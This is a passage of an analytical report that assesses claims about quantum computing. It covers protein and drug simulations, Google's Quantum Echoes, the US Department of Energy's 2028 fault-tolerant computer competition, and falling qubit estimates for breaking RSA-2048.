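Q-CTRL's announcement described the experiment as a speedup in materials discovery, but the experiment did not involve a specific material. PostQuantum considers the gap between simulating a textbook model and predicting the behaviour of a real material to be wide. Even a perfect solution of the two-dimensional model would be only the start of a longer process:

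1. **Finding a candidate.** The solution might show that a certain strength of diagonal hopping favours superconductivity. Someone would then have to find a compound with that property, using calculations that include the real atoms.
2. **Making it.** The compound may be unstable, or form only under high pressure or with too many defects.
3. **Building a device.** The material has to work at a practical temperature and in contact with the other materials in a chip or cable.
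4. **Manufacturing it.** A factory has to produce it reliably and at an acceptable cost, which usually requires new equipment and suppliers.

The insulator in modern transistors shows how long this can take. By the late 1990s, the layer of silicon dioxide that separates a transistor's gate from its channel had become so thin that chipmakers expected current to leak through it. A hafnium-based insulator could be thicker and still let the gate control the transistor equally well. Chemists already knew how to make hafnium oxide, so the first two steps were largely done. But it worked badly with silicon gates, so engineers had to replace them with metal ones. Intel announced working transistors with the new materials in 2003 and began selling processors that used them in late 2007. The whole process took about a decade, including four years after the transistors worked in the laboratory.

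Faster simulation would shorten only part of that time. If calculations take up one year of a ten-year process, even instant answers would save at most a year. The saving could be larger for superconductors, where the lack of a theory may be holding back the search. A superconductor that needed little cooling could reduce the energy lost in power lines and perhaps in data centre wiring. But experimenters found the cuprates without a theory to guide them, and a correct theory might show that the model's superconductivity can't survive at much higher temperatures. If a quantum computer identified a promising material in 2030, and the material was developed as quickly as the hafnium insulator, it would reach AI hardware around 2040.

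## Proteins and drug candidates

As with new materials, calculation is only an early step in developing a drug. Some of the most widely reported results from quantum hardware concern proteins and drug-like molecules, including a simulation of a protein system with 12,635 atoms, a search for cancer drugs, and a proposed way to measure the shape of molecules. In each case, a classical computer could have done the quantum processor's share of the work at least as well for the molecules involved. Cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, is a more serious candidate for a quantum advantage, but classical computers still do better in the latest cost comparison.

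### The 12,635-atom simulation

Merz, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing*, calculated the energy of trypsin, a digestive enzyme, with a small molecule that blocks it and 3,135 water molecules. They also simulated T4 lysozyme, a common test protein, with another small molecule attached. Their goal was to find the binding energy, the energy of the complex minus the energies of its separate parts, which drug designers use to judge how strongly a candidate binds to its target.

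The trypsin system has 31,795 orbitals, far too many for any accurate method to treat at once. The researchers therefore created one fragment for each atom, containing that atom and the nearby orbitals most strongly entangled with it. They solved the fragments separately and combined the results. Classical computers solved the hydrogen fragments exactly, because these had fewer than 13 orbitals. The researchers used a 156-qubit IBM processor for the other fragments, which had up to 45 orbitals. The largest fragment used 94 qubits, two for each orbital and four extra.

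Merz and colleagues assigned fragments by size, although Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Computing Simulates 12,635-Atom Protein*, writes that the quantum processor handled the clusters where classical methods struggle most. One run on the lysozyme system used 4,296 circuits, about one for each non-hydrogen atom, and nearly 3,000 of those atoms were oxygen atoms in water. Classical methods handle water well, and neither protein contains the transition metals that made the nitrogenase cofactor difficult.

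As in Do and colleagues' experiment, the quantum processor only suggested likely arrangements of the electrons, and classical computers found the best mixture. The classical computers also corrected errors in the suggestions and added related arrangements. For the largest trypsin fragment, the circuit ran 500,000 times and the final mixture contained 5 billion arrangements, or 10,000 for each run.

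The team's reported 210-fold improvement in accuracy compares the error on that fragment with the error on a different problem, the largest fragment of a 303-atom protein in earlier work. On the new fragment, a purely classical method that also mixes selected arrangements had about half the error of the quantum-assisted one, though it took about 40 times as long. The quantum-assisted method's main new step, pooling and trimming the arrangements, is also classical.

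The researchers tested three fragments in detail. The classical DMRG method found the lowest energy for all three, and the quantum-assisted energies were 0.06 to 1.5 kilocalories per mole higher. The quantum-assisted method was four to eight times faster, but it used 128 GPU nodes, while the DMRG program ran on ordinary processors. Merz and colleagues credit much of the speed to their classical software, which they plan to use in purely classical methods, and they do not claim a quantum advantage.

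They also repeated the whole calculation with coupled-cluster theory instead of the quantum-assisted method. The table gives the binding energies in kilocalories per mole. A negative number means the molecule binds.

| Calculation | Coupled cluster | Quantum-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Trypsin, simplest orbitals | +28.5 | +35.9 |
| Trypsin, with a correction for electric charge | −130.6 | −131.3 |
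| Lysozyme, simplest orbitals | +10.5 | +9.3 |
| Lysozyme, more detailed orbitals near the small molecule | −17.3 | −21.1 |

Leaving out the quantum processor changes the answers by 1 to 7 kilocalories per mole. The charge correction changes the trypsin result by 167, and the more detailed orbitals change the lysozyme result by 30. The measured free energy of binding is roughly −6 to −7 for both molecules. It includes effects the calculation omits, such as entropy, but the trypsin result is too far off for a better fragment solver to fix.

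### The KRAS inhibitors

KRAS is a protein that tells cells to grow, and mutated forms of it drive many cancers. Ghazi Vakili, Gorgulla and colleagues used a 16-qubit IBM processor to help design molecules that block KRAS (*Quantum Computing-Enhanced Algorithm Unveils Novel Inhibitors for KRAS*, 2024). Nature Biotechnology published the study in 2025.

Most of the model is a classical neural network that generates molecules as strings of symbols. The quantum part is a circuit with adjustable angles. Each measurement of the circuit gives 16 random bits, which the network uses as an extra input. Software scores the resulting molecules, and training adjusts the circuit so that bit strings that lead to good scores appear more often.

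The team trained the model on about 650 known KRAS inhibitors from the literature, 850,000 variations they generated from those, and the best 250,000 of 100 million molecules that a classical program had screened. They then generated a million molecules from each version of the model, filtered them with software, and asked chemists to help choose the finalists.

They synthesized 15 molecules, and two showed activity against KRAS:

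- **ISM061-018-2** bound to a common cancer-causing form of KRAS with a strength of 1.4 micromolar. Drugs often bind about a thousand times more tightly. In cells, it also disrupted an unrelated pair of proteins, though it was two to three times less potent there.
- **ISM061-22** did not bind to that form, but it disrupted the interaction between KRAS and a partner protein in cells. The effect was two to eight times stronger for mutated forms than for the normal one.

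Both successes came from the versions with a quantum component, although the 15 molecules also included some from the purely classical version. Two successes are only weak evidence that the quantum component helped. If ten of the 15 had come from the quantum versions, for example, the two successes would both be from those versions by chance 43% of the time.

The computational comparison is also weak. On a standard test with three other proteins, 79–91% of the quantum-assisted model's molecules passed a set of chemical filters, compared with at most 78% for the classical models. But the researchers used those filters as the reward in training. On two of the three proteins, the best classical models found molecules with better predicted binding.

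For KRAS, the team compared the model with the same kind of network without the quantum circuit. Adding the circuit increased the share of molecules that passed the filters, but predicted binding was similar. This comparison doesn't show that the quantum effects mattered, because removing the circuit also removes a trainable source of random bits. A better control would replace the circuit with a classical source of the same size.

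The work didn't need quantum hardware. A 16-qubit state has only 65,536 amplitudes, which a phone can store, and the researchers also ran the circuit on a classical simulator. Ghazi Vakili and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish a quantum advantage and that the best classical algorithms might match or beat them.

### Quantum Echoes

Google announced its Quantum Echoes experiment in October 2025. The processor runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit backwards. Without the disturbance, every qubit would return to its starting state, so measuring a distant qubit shows how far the disturbance has spread. The largest runs repeat this round trip so that the many ways the disturbance can spread interfere with each other.

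Google reported that its 65-qubit experiment ran 13,000 times faster than the best classical algorithm would run on a leading supercomputer. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2025) says that the largest measurements exceed the capacity of known classical algorithms. *Our quantum hardware* (Chen and Devoret, 2025) calls the result the first "verifiable quantum advantage". The output is an average that another quantum computer could reproduce, unlike the random bit strings from Google's earlier experiments. Better classical algorithms could still reduce the speedup, as they did for Q-CTRL's simulation, but Google's two-dimensional grid of qubits is much harder for tensor networks to simulate than Q-CTRL's chain.

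The proposed use is in nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard way to study molecules. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and the distance between two of them can be worked out from the strength of their interaction. This interaction weakens quickly with distance, so current methods can measure carbon–carbon distances only up to about 0.6 nanometres. An echo travels through many nuclei in turn, so it could reveal distances of 2 to 6 nanometres. But the signal is hard to interpret without simulating all the nuclei together, which is the proposed task for the quantum computer.

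Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, tried this on two small molecules. They produced echoes in real samples, simulated the echoes that different candidate shapes would give, and chose the best match. They did the simulations on both a quantum processor and a classical computer:

| Quantity | Quantum simulation | Classical simulation |
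|---|---|---|
| Distance between two hydrogen atoms in toluene (nanometres) | 0.244 ± 0.004 | 0.247 ± 0.001 |
| Angle between the two rings of dimethylbiphenyl (degrees) | 40 ± 3 | 41.5 ± 0.2 |

Classical computers could easily simulate both molecules. The larger one needed 15 qubits, or 32,768 amplitudes. The classical results were more precise, partly because they used more of the laboratory data. The 13,000-fold speedup came from circuits that did not represent these molecules.

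The quantum simulation of the larger molecule also depended on classical simulation. Google's AI coding agent AlphaEvolve designed the circuits by comparing candidates with a full set of exact classical results, and reduced the average error from 10.4% to 0.8%. That procedure can't work directly on molecules too large to simulate classically. The circuits used at most 792 two-qubit gates, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that standard methods would need 100,000 to a million gates for a system of 50 nuclei. They don't expect better hardware alone to close that gap.

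### Cytochrome P450

Cytochrome P450 enzymes break down most medicines. A drug may not work if they break it down too quickly, and it may be unsafe if the breakdown products are toxic. *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450* (Goings, White and colleagues, 2022) studied four states of the enzyme and found that standard classical methods should work for three of them. The fourth, Compound I, is the one that reacts with the drug. It has two low-energy states with different total spins. In one of the paper's models, their energies differed by only 0.02 kilocalories per mole, too little to tell which is lower in the real enzyme.

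For a model of Compound I with 58 orbitals, Goings and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer would need 4.6 million physical qubits and 73 hours. Algorithms have since improved. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind used teams of AI agents to search for more efficient circuits and check them with formal proofs. The agents cut the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates 2.5-fold, to 4.4 × 10^11. The circuit uses fewer than 481 logical qubits but still needs more than 900 million T gates, while researchers expect early fault-tolerant machines to manage about a million operations.

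Classical methods have improved too. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared quantum and classical costs for seven molecular models, including the 58-orbital one. For that model, they estimated that a trapped-ion quantum computer would need 14.8 million physical qubits and about 21 hours. At $7,000 an hour, computing one energy would cost about $146,000. The hourly rate is very optimistic, because it is what customers pay today for a 36-qubit machine. The paper's figures imply that the classical calculation would cost less than $29,000, although the researchers had to extrapolate because their calculation had not fully converged. A quantum computer with a faster checking cycle could finish sooner and cost less.

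Classical computers were cheaper for six of the seven models. For the seventh, the nitrogenase cofactor, the result depended on how Koh and colleagues extrapolated the classical cost.

They also found that earlier DMRG energies for some smaller models of Compound I were up to 20 kilocalories per mole too high, because the calculations had converged to the wrong state. This shows that classical results need independent checks, but a quantum computer could have the same problem. For one of these models, a starting state taken from the wrong solution had less than a ten-billionth as much overlap with the best available ground state as one taken from the right solution.

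Predicting how a drug behaves at body temperature usually takes about a million energy calculations, so each should take seconds or less, according to *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization*. At 73 hours each, a million would take more than 8,000 years. Training AI models on a smaller set of accurate energies could reduce the number needed. The 58 orbitals also cover only part of the enzyme's active site. Goings and colleagues estimated that a 500-orbital calculation would need about 9,000 logical qubits and 1.5 trillion Toffoli gates, which would take nearly six months at 10 microseconds per gate.

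### Where calculation matters in drug development

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years or more and often costs over $2.5 billion, according to Ghazi Vakili and colleagues. Researchers choose a target, find molecules that affect it, improve the best ones, and test them in cells, animals and people. Calculation is most useful for finding and improving molecules, because it helps chemists decide which ones to make. Better predictions at this stage could save months of laboratory work and produce better candidates. This would benefit patients but would not make AI systems more capable.

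The choice of target depends mainly on biology, and clinical trials take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, most often because they don't work well enough or are too toxic. An accurate binding energy doesn't show whether blocking a protein will treat the disease. Calculations on P450 enzymes could help avoid some toxic drugs, but companies already routinely test how liver enzymes break down their candidates, so a quantum computer would have to provide information those tests don't.

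## The US plan for a scientifically useful quantum computer in 2028

The chemistry and materials problems in the last few sections need error-corrected machines far larger than any now running. The US Department of Energy wants companies to demonstrate the first scientifically useful machine in 2028. In September 2026 it opened a competition with up to $215 million in planned funding, and in October it published eight scientific applications for judging the results. The goal is a machine that can run about 200 times as many hard operations as the largest recent experiment. Most published designs for useful calculations need at least ten times as many operations as that goal, and some need millions of times as many.

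### The competition

The 2028 date comes from an April letter by Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science. Gil (2026) asked the department's science advisers for a roadmap to an error-corrected quantum computer in 2028, large enough for "revolutionary scientific advances". In June the Department of Energy (2026) announced an initiative called Quantum Genesis and gave the computer's size as "the low hundreds" of logical qubits.

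The Quantum Genesis Q Competition opened to private companies on 17 September, with applications due on 19 October. MeriTalk describes two phases. In Phase I, each chosen company can earn up to $1.5 million for early milestones. In Phase II, teams that demonstrate a working machine with at least 100 logical qubits share $100 million. Teams that reach 150 logical qubits share another $50 million, and teams that reach 200 share a further $50 million. The Phase II pools total $200 million, which leaves enough for ten full Phase I awards.

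Only $2.5 million of this money comes from the fiscal 2026 budget, which is less than two full Phase I awards, and Congress would have to provide the rest. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, Congress had still not passed a fiscal 2027 budget for the programme in late November, and the department was running on stopgap funding that ends on 11 December. A separate $45 million call, with $14 million from the fiscal 2026 budget, is for national laboratories to build a testbed that independently checks companies' machines.

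### Hundreds of millions of operations, or 100,000?

Reports differ on how long a calculation the machine must complete. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race* gives the target as hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations. Quantum Computing Report (2026), a trade publication, wrote in June that the competition would require 100,000 hard operations.

The smaller number comes from a request for information that the department sent to companies in May, before it designed the competition. According to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Energy Issues RFI for 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer*, the request described a computer with 150 to 250 logical qubits, at least 100,000 hard operations, and no more than one error per 100 million operations.

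The two numbers almost certainly count different things. Fault-tolerant operations include the easy ones, which usually far outnumber the hard ones. Suppose a machine with 200 logical qubits runs 100,000 hard operations one after another, and each takes five steps. Every qubit must either do something or wait without an error at each step, so the total is 100 million qubit-steps. The error rate in the May request also fits this reading. At one error per 100 million operations, a program of that length would have about one error on average, while a program with 100,000 operations could tolerate an error rate a thousand times higher.

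A November announcement by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, IBM and the chipmaker AMD also suggests that only some of the hundreds of millions of operations are hard ones. According to FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction*, the announcement equates the competition's target with a 230-fold increase in hard operations over current experiments. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit with 468 hard operations, and 230 times that is about 108,000. If the hundreds of millions were all hard operations, the increase would be more than 200,000-fold.

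The smaller number is comparable with resource estimates, which count hard operations. In its May request, the department estimated that broad scientific impact would take more than 1,000 logical qubits and about a billion hard operations, which it expects in the early to mid 2030s. The 2028 machine would run a ten-thousandth as many hard operations.

### The eight applications

The department published its Quantum Genesis Priority Applications on 8 October. The Vanguard USA reports that each application has example targets meant to be small enough for a first machine, and that companies must compare their results with the best known classical methods.

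The department's supercomputers already work on many of these applications. Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues at the department's main scientific computing centre identified materials science, quantum chemistry and high-energy physics as the parts of the workload where quantum computers could help, in *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025). These fields account for more than half of the centre's computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *NERSC Study Sees Quantum Computing Nearing Practical Use For U.S. Science*.

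Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, give a way to judge how close each application is to use. The researchers, all at Google Quantum AI, divide the work into five stages:

1. Finding a quantum algorithm with a speedup in theory.
2. Finding specific problems on which it should beat the best classical method.
3. Connecting those problems to a real use in which the advantage survives all practical costs.
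4. Working out how many qubits and operations the calculation needs, and reducing them.
5. Using it in practice.

Researchers can skip a stage. In much of quantum chemistry, they assumed that certain molecules were too hard for classical computers and went straight to counting gates, so there are detailed Stage IV estimates although Stage II is still in doubt. The table applies the stages to the eight applications.

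| Application | Stage of the most advanced work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction mechanisms in complex chemical systems | IV, with II in doubt | A useful molecule that classical computers can't handle |
| Reaction dynamics in complex chemical systems | I | Specific reactions that classical methods are known to get wrong |
| Equilibrium and ground states of quantum materials | IV, with II in doubt | Enough qubits to go beyond the best approximate classical methods |
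| Materials out of equilibrium and in extreme environments | IV, for fusion | A far larger machine |
| Dynamics and thermalization of strongly interacting matter | I, with some estimates | Small problems that are provably or convincingly hard classically |
| Physics at high density | I | The same |
| Nuclear structure and interactions | I | The same |
| Linear systems and partial differential equations | I | A real problem where the speedup survives loading and readout |

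Babbush and colleagues place linear systems, differential equations and general quantum simulation in Stage I, and their team's case studies on fusion, batteries and drugs in Stage III. They say Stage V is still empty because no quantum computer has shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. The other entries are judgements based on applying their definitions to the evidence.

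The example target for the last row is a turbulent fluid flow, which looks particularly difficult. Fluid equations are nonlinear, and Carleman linearization, the method in the neural network training proposal, works when disturbances die away. In turbulence, friction is too weak to damp the nonlinear effects. A quantum computer would need another method and then have to return something more useful than a quantum state that encodes the whole flow.

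Babbush and colleagues advise starting from an algorithm with a proven advantage and looking for problems that fit it, because starting from an industrial problem rarely works. The department's advisers recommend roughly the opposite, that scientific challenges should define the requirements for algorithms and hardware (Grassellino 2026, *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report*). The two approaches overlap on seven of the eight applications, all of them simulations of quantum systems. They conflict on the eighth, differential equations, where the need is obvious but nobody has a suitable algorithm.

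The advisers' slides cite IBM's simulation of a 12,635-atom protein system as a sign of approaching scientific relevance. They also repeat its 210-fold gain in accuracy, which is weak evidence of progress because it compares errors on two different problems. Similar disputes could arise in the competition, because the department named its eight applications "with no public benchmarks", according to *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026). Without a fixed problem and a classical score to beat, a company can choose a comparison that favors it.

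### What two of the applications need

One example of a target problem is calculating the ground-state energy of the Fermi-Hubbard model with some of the electrons missing, on grids larger than classical computers can handle. Earl Campbell estimated in *Early fault-tolerant simulations of the Hubbard model* (2020) that useful calculations of this kind could take around a million Toffoli gates, ten times the 2028 target, to get the energy to within about half a percent.

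A precision of half a percent is too coarse for the main scientific question. The striped and superconducting states are within about 0.0006t per site of each other in energy, or 0.04t for an 8 × 8 grid. For 64 sites with a repulsion of 8t, λ in the formula for phase estimation steps is 384t, so the calculation needs about 16,000 steps. A standard circuit uses about 1,300 T gates per step, for a total of about 20 million T gates, or 200 times the target.

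The number of qubits is also a limit. At two per site, even 200 logical qubits can hold at most a 10 × 10 grid, with none left over for the calculation. Neural networks on classical computers have already handled 32 × 32 grids. A quantum computer's answer on a smaller grid could still be a valuable check on those networks, whose results depend on their design.

Simulating how the electrons move over time takes far fewer operations. On an 8 × 8 grid, each short time step needs roughly 3,000 hard operations if the machine applies identical rotations in batches. A machine limited to 100,000 of these operations could then run about 30 steps, the number Q-CTRL used to reach time 6 on a chain. Earlier two-dimensional experiments stopped at time 2. If a 2028 machine produces a result that classical computers can't match, the result will probably come from this kind of simulation.

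The other example is stopping power, the energy a charged particle loses per unit of distance as it passes through a material. Designers of fusion devices need it to predict how fuel heats up and how reactor walls wear. A quantum computer would simulate the particle and the surrounding electrons as they evolve together, and measure the particle's energy at several moments to calculate the stopping power. Quantum computers are better suited to calculating change over time, as in this example, than to finding a ground state.

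Stopping power is also far more demanding to calculate. In 2023, researchers at Google, Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere estimated that a calculation for particles in fusion fuel, beyond the reach of classical computers, would need about as many logical qubits as the nitrogenase cofactor and a hundred times as many Toffoli gates. The best cofactor estimates then were about 2,000 logical qubits and at least 5 billion gates, so stopping power would need at least 500 billion gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, that many would take about two months. Better algorithms have since cut the cofactor's gate count by a factor of more than ten, and could do the same for stopping power.

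| Machine or calculation | Logical qubits | Hard operations | Relative to the 2028 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and University of Chicago, July 2026 | 70 | 468 | 0.005 |
| Department of Energy target, 2028 | at least 100 | about 100,000 | 1 |
| Fermi-Hubbard ground state, half a percent accuracy | over 128 | about 1 million | 10 |
| Fermi-Hubbard ground state, stripes against superconductivity | about 160 | about 20 million | 200 |
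| Cytochrome P450, 58 orbitals | under 481 | over 900 million | 9,000 |
| Department's estimate for broad scientific impact | over 1,000 | about 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Stopping power, 2023 estimate | about 2,000 | at least 500 billion | 5 million |

### Storing, operating and running a long program

Announcements about logical qubits often do not distinguish between storing a logical qubit, performing an operation on logical qubits, and running a long program on many of them, though these differ greatly in difficulty.

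Storage of logical qubits has improved quickly. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion machines, reported in October 2026 that its Helios processor stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Errors fell about twelvefold with each step up in code distance, compared with a factor of 2.14 on Google's 2024 chip. Grassellino's slides also give 2.14 for a Harvard machine with 448 neutral atoms. This factor matters more than the current error rate because it determines how much more hardware is needed to reduce errors further. Getting from five errors per million to the rate in the May request, one per 100 million, takes three steps at a factor of 12 and nine at 2.14.

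Operations are harder than storage because an error on one logical qubit can spread to another when the two interact. On Helios, a two-qubit logical operation had an error rate of about one in 20,000, roughly ten times that of a round of storage. If this rate fell with code distance as fast as the storage error, the operation would need four more steps in distance. This estimate leaves out hard operations and the special states they use up.

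In a long program, storage and operations have to work together on every qubit at once. If 100 logical qubits each had five errors per million rounds, the machine would make an error about every 2,000 rounds. A program with 100,000 hard operations in a row needs at least 100,000 rounds, so it would hit about 50 errors before finishing. A classical computer must also interpret the error checks as fast as they arrive. Oak Ridge, IBM and AMD have put a rack of AMD chips next to IBM's quantum computers in Poughkeepsie, New York, to compare ways of doing error correction and test how they scale.

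The IBM and University of Chicago circuit comes closest to a long program, but it relied on detecting errors without repairing them. Affected runs then have to be thrown away, which becomes impractical as programs grow. If 90% of runs with 468 gates were free of errors, only about one run in 6 billion would be with 100,000 gates at the same error rate per gate.

Size is the most obvious gap. Helios has 98 physical qubits, fewer than the 100 logical qubits the competition requires. Newer error-correcting codes need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. Grassellino's slides describe an IBM code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits, compared with about 3,000 for the surface code. Nine such blocks would store 100 logical qubits in about 2,600 physical qubits, not counting the extra hardware needed for hard operations.

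Speed, by contrast, should not be a problem in 2028. At the 17 milliseconds per gate estimated earlier for trapped ions, 100,000 hard operations would take half an hour. The billion operations the department expects to need in the 2030s would take more than six months, so slower hardware will need much faster logical gates by then.

### Company plans for 2029

IBM plans to finish Starling, a machine that can run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits, in 2029. Quantinuum plans Apollo, a fully fault-tolerant machine with hundreds of logical qubits, for the same year. Both dates are a year after the department's goal, so each company would have to speed up its schedule or enter with an intermediate machine. Gil told reporters that about 100 logical qubits would be possible "as early as" 2028, which is weaker than predicting that companies will get there.

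IBM has a good record on physical hardware. In 2020 it promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. Its longer-term plans have been less reliable. In 2022 it planned a system with more than 4,000 qubits, called Kookaburra, for 2025. IBM then turned to smaller chips with lower error rates and gave the name Kookaburra to a different device due in 2026. The change was sensible, since more qubits with high error rates would not have helped much, but it shows that IBM may replace a machine on its roadmap before the planned date.

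The new Kookaburra is IBM's most informative test before Starling, because it combines quantum memory with a unit that processes the stored logical qubits. According to S&P Global (2026), as of August IBM planned to unveil this module by the end of the year, along with a processor that can run circuits of 7,500 gates, up from 5,000. A long delay to Kookaburra would be a strong reason to expect Starling to be late.

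Quantinuum has also kept its main promises. In 2020 its predecessor at Honeywell pledged to raise quantum volume tenfold every year for five years. Quantum volume doubles each time a machine can reliably run a random circuit one qubit wider and one layer deeper. The pledge meant going from 64 to about 6 million, and the company announced 33 million in 2025. It also launched Helios that year, as planned. But a quantum volume of 33 million corresponds to a circuit with 25 qubits and 25 layers, which is far smaller than a program of 100,000 hard operations.

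Quantinuum's published plan has only one machine between Helios and Apollo, a 192-qubit processor called Sol, due in 2027. Nearly all of the growth from about a hundred physical qubits to hundreds of reliable logical ones would therefore have to happen in the plan's last two years. Neither company has yet reached a deadline for a machine of that kind, so their record of delivering smaller devices on time is only modest evidence that they will deliver in 2029.

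## Forecasting when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist

IBM and Quantinuum plan machines with hundreds of logical qubits for 2029. Most published forecasts concern a larger machine, a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, which could break widely used public-key encryption such as RSA-2048. Their dates range from 2030 to 2058. Hardware progress is hard to predict, and estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to break RSA-2048 have also fallen. The leading estimate in 2019 was 20 million. By October 2026, one company had estimated 72,000.

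### What breaking RSA-2048 involves

RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can find the two prime factors of a large public number, which in RSA-2048 has 2,048 binary digits. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm finds them from a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7, which leave remainders of 1, 7, 4, 13 and then 1 again when divided by 15. The remainders repeat every four steps, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50, and 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 while 50 shares the factor 5. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for a classical computer to find. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of powers and uses interference to find the pattern's length.

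Most of the computation goes into calculating the remainders. The formulas in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) give a requirement of about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates. The paper assumes one error per 1,000 physical operations, a square grid on which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours, an error-checking cycle of 1 microsecond and a reaction time of 10 microseconds. On that hardware, the calculation would take eight hours with 20 million physical qubits.

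Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept all of those assumptions and reduced the number of physical qubits needed to 897,864. The largest saving came from an idea that three other researchers published in 2024. The machine works with remainders modulo some 20,000 small primes, one prime at a time, and keeps only an approximate 33-bit running total instead of storing 2,048-bit numbers. This reduces the calculation to about 1,400 logical qubits. Of these, 1,280 hold the input and are idle most of the time, so Gidney stored them in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each logical qubit instead of 1,352. He also shrank the area that prepares the special states needed for hard operations.

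The smaller machine is slower, taking five days to perform 6.5 billion Toffoli gates over about nine runs of 12 hours each. Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions.

### From a million qubits to 72,000

Nine months later, Webster and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum, a Sydney startup, changed the assumption about connections by using codes that need links between qubits that are not neighbours. With the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time as before, their machine would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits and take about a month.

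The links in that design change during the calculation, but the wiring in superconducting chips is fixed when they are made. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026) therefore gives each qubit permanent links to at most eight others, which raises the estimate to about 120,000 qubits. On 22 October Iceberg announced a lower figure of 72,000 qubits and 3.7 days, or 99,000 qubits and 5 days with permanent links. The company has not published a paper to support these numbers, according to *Pinnacle Architecture* (Ivezic, 2026), an analysis on the site PostQuantum.

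In the same month as the 72,000-qubit estimate, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated 22,593 qubits for the type of hardware that Alice & Bob is developing. The table multiplies each machine's number of qubits by its running time to give qubit-days.

| Estimate | Connections and qubits assumed | Physical qubits | Expected time | Qubit-days |
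|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Nearest neighbours on a grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Nearest neighbours on a grid | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026, revised in May | Longer links that can change | 94,000 | 1 month | 2.8 million |
| Webster, Peham and Cohen, September 2026 | Eight permanent links per qubit | 120,000 | 1 month | 3.6 million |
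| Iceberg, October 2026 | Longer links that can change | 72,000 | 3.7 days | 270,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits without bit flips | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 71,000 |

Between 2019 and May 2026, the estimated number of qubits needed to break the code fell by a factor of more than 200, but qubit-days fell by a factor of only 2.4. Most of the reduction in qubits came from running a smaller machine for longer. The October estimates reduce both numbers, but one has no accompanying paper and the other depends on qubits that nobody has made.

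The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. Alice & Bob's researchers have reached an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if the time between bit flips were an hour.

Iceberg's designs depend on fast decoding, the classical calculation that works out where errors occurred. Webster and colleagues simulated their codes with a decoder that finds the most likely errors but is far too slow to keep up with a running machine. Gidney objected that they assume the same reaction time he did, although their decoding problem is much harder. Ivezic reports that IBM has a decoder that takes less than half a microsecond on a code of distance 12, but Iceberg's February design needs distance 24. Scott Aaronson pointed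 out that the designs also assume engineers can control 100,000 qubits as well as they now control about 100.

Estimates also depend on hardware speed. Error-checking cycles on neutral atoms take around a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on superconducting chips. Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine with millisecond cycles and one error per 1,000 operations would need 9.5 million qubits to break RSA-2048 in a month. The company Oratomic has estimated that 10,000 neutral atoms would be enough, but Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the running time at 120 years. With 100,000 atoms it would be 97 days.

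For these reasons, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates that make similar hardware assumptions. In those estimates, the number of qubits needed fell about 1.7-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. A trend line drawn from Gidney's 2025 estimate to Iceberg's 72,000 would instead fall sixfold a year. By early 2029 it would be below 1,400 physical qubits, fewer than the number of logical qubits a machine would need.

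Sources disagree even about past estimates. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate at a billion qubits, while Ivezic says the published paper gives about 220 million. Estimates are also still falling. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* described a circuit, designed with the help of language models, that needs less than a sixth as many hard operations as Gidney's.

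### Extrapolating the hardware

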